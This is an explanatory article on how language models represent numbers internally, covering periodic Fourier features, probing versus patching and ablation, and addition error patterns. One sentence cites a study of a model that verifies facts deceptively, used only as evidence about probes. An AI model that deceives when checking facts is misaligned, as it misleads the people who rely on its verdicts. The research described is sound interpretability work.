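# How language models represent numbers internally: periodic features, helices and parallel pathways

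## How is a number stored and studied inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its design treats numbers like words. It turns both "17" and "cat" into vectors, which are long lists of numerical values, and computes with those. Since about 2024, several research groups have found a regular structure in the vectors for whole numbers. One part tracks a number's magnitude, or approximate size. Other parts rise and fall in cycles of 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and so encode remainders such as the last digit. Models use these repeating parts to add, but it is much less clear what else they use them for.

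This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field's methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, before the network processes it. Whether a number is a single token depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, has one for each integer from 0 to 361, and Pythia-6.9B has one for each from 0 to 557, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The cut-offs at 361 and 557 presumably arise because most tokenizers compress text by giving tokens to frequent strings, whatever the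 strings mean.

Other model families split every number into single digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen among them. With such a tokenizer, 9 is one token and 10 is two, as *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows for Qwen and Gemma, while Llama 3 uses one token for each. Its tokenizer splits longer numbers from the left into groups of three digits, *IGC* (2025) reports, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Most experiments on number representations use numbers that are a single token, since there is then one vector to examine.

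The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. The row for 17 is its embedding, and it is the same in every text. In GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding has 4,096 values.

From there on the vector changes. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that starts as the embedding and that every layer reads and adds to. A layer makes two kinds of addition:

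new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what their streams hold, and writes a transformed version of the mix into the current stream. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean one of the values just after the nonlinear function. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary,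 and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Because everything enters the stream by addition, the stream can hold many pieces of information at once, in different directions of the space. For this reason, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory. Researchers call a direction or shape that tracks some property a feature. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on what the model does. Work on numbers often uses the word for the pattern alone, so "the model has a period-10 feature" may mean only that the pattern is present, not that it affects the model's behavior.

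A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one next token. Given the prompt "17+25=", the model must produce the answer at the position of the equals sign, but the two numbers enter at earlier positions. Attention heads must therefore carry information about the numbers to the last position, and the model must finish the sum by the final layer. When a model writes out its working, each token it writes starts a new forward pass that can draw on the earlier ones. The strongest current models write at length before they answer. Nearly all experiments on number features instead study small or older models that answer in a single pass, which is closer to mental arithmetic than to a worked solution, so their results do not automatically apply to models that write out their working.

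### Remainders as points on a circle

Dividing 17 by 10 leaves a remainder of 7, written 17 mod 10 = 7. The remainder repeats every 10 numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 all have a remainder of 7, and 10 is called the period, usually written T. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, illustrates how a model stores a number using 17, with one circle for each of four periods.

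A circle suits a remainder because remainders wrap around. On a straight scale from 0 to 9, the numbers 19 and 20 would land at opposite ends although they are neighbours. The alternative is to place n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Each step from n to n + 1 then turns the point by 360/T degrees, and after T steps it is back where it began. For 17 this gives:

| Period T | 17 mod T | Angle | Point (cos, sin) | Also at this point |
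|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 1, 3, 5, … |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, … |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 27, 37, … |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 117, 217, 317, … |

With period 2 the sine is always zero, so that "circle" is really two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

The scheme is redundant, because a number's remainder mod 100 determines the other three remainders. Goodfire treats why a model would keep the small circles as an open question, but guesses that it is because large circles are imprecise. On the period-100 circle, 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would blur them, whereas on the period-2 circle they sit on opposite sides. Even all four circles together cannot distinguish 17 from 117, so a model also needs the number's magnitude.

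Nobody finds these circles by staring at 4,096 columns of values. The usual instrument is a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Take a single coordinate of the embedding and list its values x(0), x(1), …, x(999) in counting order. The power of that list at period T is

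[ (Σ x(n) cos(2πn/T))² + (Σ x(n) sin(2πn/T))² ] / 1000

where each sum runs over all thousand numbers. If the coordinate goes up and down in step with a wave of period T, the products mostly have the same sign and the sum grows large. If it does not, they cancel. A coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at period 2 and none anywhere else. Adding up the power over all coordinates gives one figure per period, and a Fourier spike is a period whose figure stands out from its neighbours.

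The transform only tests waves that fit into the range a whole number of times, so the choice of range matters. A range of 1,000 is convenient because 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide it. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on its single-token integers but left out 361 and stopped at 360, which has more divisors. They applied the transform to the residual stream after the first layer instead of to the raw embeddings, and they treated the long periods with caution. Their caution seems justified, because a coordinate that simply grows with n also produces power at long periods, even though it isn't circular.

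Spikes at short periods also need careful interpretation. Any pattern that repeats every 10 numbers without being a perfect wave, such as a coordinate that is large only for numbers ending in 7, has power at period 10 and also at 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. A spike at period 2 may therefore come from such a pattern rather than from a separate feature for even and odd. A spike at period 10 shows that the average embedding differs between last digits. It doesn't guarantee that the last digit can be read from an individual embedding, because numbers that share a last digit may be scattered so widely around their average that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the spike is.

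### Reading a property and testing its use

To test whether a remainder can be read from a model's activations (the vectors that arise as it runs), researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from those activations. Fu and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts n mod T from the embedding of n. There are only 1,000 numbers, and an embedding can have more coordinates than that, so such a regression could fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, even a random one. It therefore has to be judged on numbers it has not seen. They fit it on nine tenths of the numbers, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth held out each time. They report the score as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect prediction, because an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing for telling odd from even but well above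 chance for naming the last digit.

If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the remainder in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but the model may never use it. For example, in the prompt "17+25=", a probe might read the remainder without error from the vector at "17" after the last layer, even though that vector can't affect the answer because no layers remain to carry its information to the equals sign.

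Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both halves of this mismatch in one network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kinds of layer as a language model, to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. In its last layers, probes on the image patches that contained shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from a different image left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did much worse, but moving a patch's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image made the model answer 2. A probe's poor accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent. Because the study tested one small model on artificial pictures, it shows that the mismatch can occur but not how often.

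*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides related evidence from a language model that verifies facts either truthfully or deceptively. The paper splits the model's activations into many features and ranks them by how much a probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

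Showing that a model uses information in its activations requires changing them. In patching, a researcher replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another. Kantamneni and Tegmark do this with pairs of sums. For example, they run the model on "17+25=" and save the residual stream at the first number, at some layer. They then run it on "63+25=", where the right answer is 88, and overwrite the stream at the same place with the saved vector. If the logit for 42 goes up, the saved vector carried information about 17 that later layers use. They average the rise over 100 such pairs. The same procedure can test a theory of how the number is represented. Researchers replace the saved vector with an idealised one, computed from a formula that includes a few circles, and check whether the model responds as it did to the saved vector.

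In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs. Patching tests whether a piece of the activations is enough to shift the answer, while ablation tests whether the model can do without it, so the two can give different results. Ferrando and colleagues describe how ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Zeroing a component can push the stream to values that later layers never receive in ordinary use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Later components can also compensate for the loss, which makes an important component look dispensable. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of removing random components of the same size.

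The strength of an intervention also affects what we can conclude from it. Goodfire changed a model's answers by moving its activations along the number circles, and reports that it enlarged the circles to many times their natural size when doing so. This shows that the circles can change the answer, but not how much they affect it at their natural size.

### Facts that are settled but not worked out

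Addition is the case researchers have studied most, and there a small model often computes the exact answer. But people also put questions to models that a single forward pass may have no way of answering exactly. Three examples:

- Is 989 prime? (No: it is 23 × 43.)
- What is the last digit of 4,837 × 6,259? (It is 3.)
- A short program adds up the squares of the numbers from 1 to 20 and prints the total. What does it print? (2,870.)

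Arithmetic fixes each answer, but someone who has not done the arithmetic can still be unsure of it. Uncertainty about a claim whose truth is settled but has not been worked out is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and thinking cannot tell us how the coin fell. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we have not calculated it, in which case we can find the answer by thinking alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes logical uncertainty more generally as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

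Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the logician's sense of "follows", so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. Limited reasoners are not that sure, but some of their guesses are still better than others. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, give the extreme example of a power of 3 so large that nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. They argue that the probability of that digit being a 1 is about 30%, because that is how often powers of 3 begin with a 1 and there is no apparent quick way to make a better estimate.

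That answer comes from a heuristic, a rule that improves a guess without computing the answer. Heuristics could also help with the three examples above, and the number features seem suited to them. An even number above 2 is never prime, though this does not help with 989. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, here 7 and 9, and a period-10 circle records those digits. A sense of magnitude is enough to rule out 50 or 50,000 as the program's output.

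A language model also produces quick guesses of this kind. If it has to answer immediately whether 989 is prime, it assigns some probability to "yes" and some to "no". Those guesses might come from its number features, or from something else, such as lists of primes in the training text or a tendency to answer "yes" for odd numbers that look hard to divide. A more informative test than reading 989's remainders from the residual stream with a probe would be to replace the part of the stream that marks 989 as odd with the corresponding part from an even number, and see whether the probability of "yes" falls. The probe alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

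## Why are models' wrong sums often off by a multiple of ten?

Mistakes in addition gave an early sign that language models use remainders and don't merely store them. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on sums of two numbers up to 260. Most of the wrong answers still had the right last digit, so they were off by 10, 20 or another multiple of 10.

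| Model | Share of wrong sums off by a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| GPT-J | 93% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |

Wrong answers picked at random would miss by a multiple of 10 only about one time in ten. Phi-2's 73% is far above that. So is GPT-4's 100%, though it may describe only a handful of answers, because GPT-4 probably made few errors on sums this small. We would expect a model that simply computes the sum with some noise to be off mostly by 1 or 2 rather than by a multiple of 10.

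Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to the parts of the model that estimate the size of the sum, rather than the parts that compute its remainders. Researchers had already found periodic features in small networks trained on remainder arithmetic, where numbers wrap around. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so it was less obvious that a model would use periodic features there.

### How a last digit corrects a rough estimate

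Suppose a model has the exact last digit of a sum and a rough estimate of its size. Call the true sum s and the estimate s + e, where e is the estimate's error. The numbers with the right last digit are …, s − 10, s, s + 10, …, spaced 10 apart. If the model picks the one nearest to its estimate, it picks s whenever e lies between −5 and 5. A larger slip takes it to a neighbour:

error in the answer = 10 × (e/10, rounded to the nearest whole number)

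The answer is therefore either exactly right or off by a multiple of 10, however bad the estimate is.

In 15 + 93 = 108, the last digits 5 and 3 give a last digit of 8. If the model's estimate of the sum is 111, the candidates 98, 108 and 118 are 13, 3 and 7 away, so the model correctly picks 108. If the estimate is 114, then 108 is 6 away and 118 is 4 away, so the model answers 118. If the estimate is 125, the model answers 128, which is off by 20.

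The same reasoning works for any period T, because an exact remainder mod T determines the sum as long as the estimate is off by less than T/2. With a remainder mod 100, the estimate could be off by almost 50, though so fine a remainder may be harder for a model to compute correctly. A model can also combine short periods. The remainders mod 2 and mod 5 together determine the last digit. For example, 8 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

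A network can do this by adding logits, without a separate rounding step. Suppose some components raise the logits of all numbers near 111, in a broad hump, and others raise the logits of every number ending in 8. If the hump is symmetric, the number ending in 8 closest to the hump's peak gets the highest total.

### Waves in the outputs of GPT-2-XL

To test whether a model works this way, Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a single token for each number up to 520, so they limited the two numbers being added to 260 or less. They wrote each sum in one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", and fine-tuned the model on 27,400 of these sums. It then got 99.74% of 3,420 new sums right, making about nine mistakes.

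The first experiment used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the model's final matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a provisional answer at every depth. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the right one. The model seems to approximate first and refine later, rather than look up a memorised answer in one step.

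They then applied the final matrix to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. For 15 + 93, the layer 33 MLP raised the logits of even numbers, and the layer 40 attention output raised the logits of numbers that match 108 mod 5 and mod 10. Most MLPs also raised the logits of numbers close to 108.

Each such output is a list of 521 logits, one for every number from 0 to 520. The waves in its Fourier transform have periods of 520/k, for k from 1 to 260. Across the test set and the last 15 layers, only a few high-frequency (short-period) waves were strong, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 fits into 10 exactly four times, so it can help single out one last digit. The MLPs also had strong low-frequency (long-period) waves, but the attention layers did not. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final logits are enough to produce a peak at 108.

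A model would need both long and short waves to pick out the right number. A cosine of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 109, so a little noise or a slightly misplaced peak can make a wrong number score highest. A cosine of period 10 is 19% lower at 109, and one of period 2 has the opposite sign there. But these short waves are just as high at 98 and 118 as at 108, so the model needs a long wave to tell those numbers apart.

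Zhou and colleagues checked this by keeping only one wave at a time in the layers' outputs. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer had the correct parity (even or odd) 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, its answers were wrong more than 96% of the time and formed a bell curve around the correct sum.

### Removing the long or the short waves

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues ablated either the low-frequency or the high-frequency waves. They set the boundary at k = 50, a period of 10.4, so the waves of period 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 all count as high-frequency. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies, and a low-pass filter removes the high ones. Each filter replaces every output vector with the nearest vector whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74%.

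| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies (long periods) | Accuracy without high frequencies (short periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

When the low frequencies were removed from the MLPs, every error in the test set was a multiple of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100. The wrong answers still had the right last digit, but the size of the sum was off. When the high frequencies were removed from the attention layers, every error was smaller than 6, so the answers were about the right size but the last digit was no longer reliable.

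As with any ablation, some of the lost accuracy may come from feeding later layers unusual input. But such general damage would not obviously produce two such different and specific kinds of error. The amount removed does not explain the results for the MLPs either. The high-pass filter removes only 49 waves but reduced accuracy by 64 percentage points when applied to the MLPs, while the low-pass filter removes 211 and reduced it by less than 2.

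The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this model uses low frequencies for magnitude and high frequencies for remainders. It gives weaker evidence that MLPs handle the magnitude and attention handles the remainders. Removing the high frequencies from attention lowered accuracy by 21 points, and removing them from the MLPs lowered it by under 2, but removing them from both lowered it by 73. So the MLPs must also be able to supply remainders, and they seem to do so when attention can't. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the MLPs play the main role in building the sum, while attention mostly moves the two numbers into place.

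### What pretraining contributes

The fine-tuned model had been pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. To test whether pretraining mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same sums from random starting weights, for 500 passes through the data instead of 50. It reached 94.44% accuracy. Neither its number embeddings nor its layers' outputs had strong short-period waves, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct sum. A model that only approximates would make small errors like these, whereas the errors of GPT-J and GPT-4 are often multiples of ten.

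The pretrained GPT-2-XL has Fourier spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in its embeddings before any fine-tuning on addition, and the embeddings of Phi-2 and RoBERTa, an older language model from Facebook, look similar. To test whether the embeddings alone could account for the difference, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, from scratch on the sums. It got only 53.95% right. They then gave it the pretrained token embeddings, froze those, and started all the other weights at random. It learned much faster and reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The outputs of most of its layers also had the short-period waves, which the version without pretrained embeddings lacked.

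The transplant shows that pretrained embeddings are enough to let a small network learn exact addition. The periodic part may not be what helps, because pretrained embeddings also group numbers by magnitude, and random ones do not. A Fourier spike by itself also doesn't guarantee that the remainder can be read out. *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding) comes closer to isolating the periodic part by building the waves into the embeddings by hand, with two coordinates for each digit. A model with 38 million parameters, trained from scratch on these embeddings, did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion. However, the method also turns every number into a single token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic embeddings.

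### From GPT-2 to larger models

GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, did the sums without fine-tuning, but only when the prompt included four solved examples. In the last 15 layers of both models, the outputs again had strong waves with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The filtering experiments covered only the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, so the evidence for these two models is limited to the presence of the waves and errors consistent with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this evidence preliminary, although they also found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J.

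Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so Zhou and colleagues had only the models' wrong answers as evidence. They hypothesize that these models add in the same way.

That hypothesis is hard to confirm from behaviour, because a model that handled each digit separately and got one of the earlier digits wrong would also produce a wrong sum with the right last digit. Levy and Geva (2024) argue for the second explanation in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each and found that most errors were exact multiples of 10 and 100. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. They take this as evidence that the model stores each digit on its own circle.

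The 80% figure does not show whether the errors come from slipped estimates or wrong digits. If the correct sum is 108, either a slipped estimate or a wrong tens digit could produce 118. The two explanations differ when a slip crosses a hundred, because an estimate that is too high can turn 198 into 208, which changes two digits. But a slip of 10 crosses a hundred only about one time in ten, so slipped estimates would also leave most errors in a single digit. Errors of exactly 100 look more like a misread hundreds digit, but a model that had the remainder mod 100 and a very poor estimate would make them too.

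A second test from Levy and Geva is harder to explain by magnitude. They had Llama 3 8B pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared rough magnitudes should do best on the hundreds. However, the model may not use the same information to compare numbers as it does to add them.

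Some models write their answers one digit at a time, and they make these errors too. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model of this type, on 319,972 sums below 1,000. It got 3,329 wrong, and only 16% of those had a wrong last digit. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one. The model has to write the hundreds digit first, before the tens and units that determine whether anything carries over, so rounding the whole sum once can't fully explain these errors.

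In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for such errors, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. For each digit, they suggest, the model estimates the carry from the columns to its right and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens contribute 1.4 and the units 0.11, so the model should round 1.51 down to a carry of 1 and write 6. If noise pushes the estimate above 2, it writes 7 and answers 751 instead of 651. In this account the model still rounds a rough quantity, but it does so separately for each digit.

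Carrying errors also occur in larger models on much longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes began with a digit that was off by one, next to a column where the model carried when the digits summed to 9 or failed to carry when they summed to 10. If the other digits are right, such an error changes the total by exactly 10, 100 or a higher power of ten.

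Some errors point more specifically to periodic features. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a digit near the right end of the product wrong, the digit usually still had the correct parity. For example, a model might write 4 or 8 in place of 6. An off-by-one carry would flip the digit's parity, so it can't explain this pattern. A model that tracks parity separately, and more reliably than the exact digit, would produce it.

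## Which remainders can be read from number embeddings, and where do they come from?

A model can track parity separately from the exact digit only if parity can be read from its number vectors. Fu and colleagues give the most systematic account of which remainders can be read and why. Their proof that a Fourier spike does not guarantee a readable remainder casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence, because researchers had often taken a spike as a sign that a model had learned the matching remainder.

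### Spikes appear even without a model

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained system they examined. These systems included five Transformers, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and four large models with other designs, such as Mamba. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods without using a model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus and applying the Fourier transform to the counts. The spikes presumably appear because people write round numbers like 20, 50 and 100 more often than their neighbours. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have them too.

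To see whether a spike comes with a readable remainder, they trained four networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a Transformer, and the other three were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending back to earlier tokens. The recurrent networks were Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an LSTM, a design from the 1990s. All four networks developed similar spikes, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer.

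Fu and colleagues then ran linear probes on the embeddings of all four and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is

kappa = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing a last digit succeeds 10% of the time, so a probe that is right 86.9% of the time has a kappa of (0.869 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 85.4%. For the Transformer, kappa was 96% for parity and 85% for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet scored 95% and 78%. The LSTM stayed at chance for every remainder, despite its larger spike.

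### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable remainder

Sort the thousand numbers into ten groups by last digit, and average the embeddings within each group. The spike depends only on how far apart these ten averages are. Fu and colleagues prove that

power at period T and its harmonics = N × spread of the group averages

where N is the count of numbers, the harmonics are the shorter periods T/2, T/3 and so on, and the spread is the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. Nothing in this formula depends on how widely the individual numbers scatter around the average of their own group.

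According to their Theorem 1, if the power is zero, all the group averages coincide and a linear probe cannot beat chance. They state this for every linear probe, but the proof works only for probes that rely on separating averages, as logistic regression does. A different linear rule could still beat chance if, say, most even numbers lay slightly to the right of centre and a few lay far to the left, with the odd numbers arranged the other way round.

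The other part says that the power can be as large as you like while the best linear classifier stays as close to chance as you like. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 begin at 40, so nine cuts along the line separate all ten digits. Raising B to 31 moves 17 to 66, between 20 at 62 and 21 at 67, and mixes numbers with different last digits along the whole line. The best linear classifier then gets about 11% of last digits right. But the power at period 10 stays the same, because the B term has the same average in every last-digit group and so doesn't change the distances between the group averages.

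What a probe needs is a direction in which the groups are far apart compared with their own width. For a direction v, the relevant quantity is

(variance of the group averages along v) / (variance within the groups along v)

For the last digit, the largest value of this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the Transformer. The LSTM's embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, and this variation obscures the periodic signal.

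This criticism applies to evidence from spectra alone, such as the spikes Zhou and colleagues reported in the embeddings of Phi-2 and RoBERTa. It doesn't affect their filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL, because removing waves changed the model's answers.

### The remainders a linear probe can find

The table gives kappa for the 300-million-parameter Transformer and for eight pretrained models, all from the embeddings of single-token numbers.

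| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 300M | 96.1 | near 0 | 34.9 | 63.5 | near 0 | near 0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
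| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The negative scores probably reflect chance performance. Holding out a number makes its remainder slightly rarer among the training numbers, which biases the probe against the right answer.

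All the pretrained models have readable remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. The small Transformer and both GPT-2 models have no readable remainders mod 3, 7 or 9, which share no factor with 10. The remainder mod 3 is almost perfectly readable in Mamba 2.8B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, and partly readable in three others, so it doesn't fit Fu and colleagues' description of these remainders as mostly at chance in the large models too. Only DeepSeek-V3 has a readable remainder mod 7. This matters for guesses about primes, because you can't tell from a number's last digit whether it is divisible by 3 or 7.

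Model size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Mamba 2.8B does much better on mod 3 than Falcon-Mamba 7B. The models also differ in their training data and in how long they were trained, and Fu and colleagues don't try to separate these causes.

Separate codes for each digit couldn't produce the high mod 3 scores. A number has the same remainder mod 3 as the sum of its digits, so whether a number ending in 2 is a multiple of 3 depends on its other digits. With separate digit codes, a linear probe can only add up a contribution from each digit, which can't capture that dependence. Llama 3 8B must therefore have some feature for mod 3 that combines the digits, though the probe result doesn't show whether the model uses it.

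For the small Transformer, the direct mod 5 probe is right only 71% of the time, while reducing the mod 10 probe's answer mod 5 would give the right remainder at least 87% of the time. This reduction works because a number's last digit determines its remainder mod 5. The direct probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, in the same class, which is hard for a linear rule if the embeddings place them far apart. So a low kappa means that a linear probe can't get the remainder in one step, but the embedding may still contain the information in another form.

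### Do later layers have the same remainders?

The table covers only embeddings, and a later layer could work out a remainder that isn't readable there.

In an early study, *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read remainders for every modulus from 2 to 25. The probes were trained on representations of the numbers 0 to 500 taken just after the first MLP, then tested on held-out numbers and on other tokens, such as number words and Roman numerals. On held-out numbers, the six least accurate probes were for mod 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, the primes between 5 and 25. On the other tokens, only the probes for mod 2 to 6, 10, 12, 15 and 20 were right more than half the time.

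Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers of seven of the pretrained models, on numbers up to 999,999. Kappa was at least 97% for mod 2, 5 and 10, and at chance for mod 7. They did not include DeepSeek-V3 in this test and report no middle-layer results for mod 3 or 9, so the test does not show what happens to the less common remainders in the middle layers.

Those experiments concern numbers that the model reads. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied sums that a Llama model has to compute. They looked for waves of every period from 1 to 150 at the last position of prompts such as "17+25=". Waves that track the sum began to appear around layer 15. The fit was good at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and strong but less sharply defined at longer periods.

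### Reading digits and whole numbers

Levy and Geva, whose error counts suggested that models store numbers digit by digit, also tested this with probes. They fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit. Each probe was trained to map the model's activation to a point in a plane, close to the digit's place on a period-10 circle. The angle of that point gives the predicted digit. The probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third on. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and Llama's does not, so the tokenizer alone doesn't explain the result.

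They repeated this in other bases. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and every other base from 2 to 14 stayed below 20%. Parity and the remainder mod 3 could still be present despite these low scores, because a number counts as correct only if the probes get all its digits right, and numbers near 2,000 have 11 digits in base 2 and seven in base 3. If the errors were independent, reading each binary digit correctly 85% of the time would give a score of about 17%, close to Llama's 16%. Parity is the last binary digit, and a probe might read it perfectly even when the base 2 score is low.

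The digit circles are also hard to distinguish from the remainder circles described earlier. A circle for the tens digit places 37 at 0.3 of a turn, and a circle of period 100 places it at 0.37 of a turn. The two positions always differ by less than 0.1 of a turn, so a noisy activation could fit either description.

Levy and Geva then tried to change the digits. They gave Llama prompts of the form "375+0=" and, at layer 3, reversed the part of the activation that lay along one digit's circle. This should shift that digit by 5, so that changing the tens digit turns 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, although Levy and Geva, like Goodfire, tested them at far more than their natural size, in this case 19 times.

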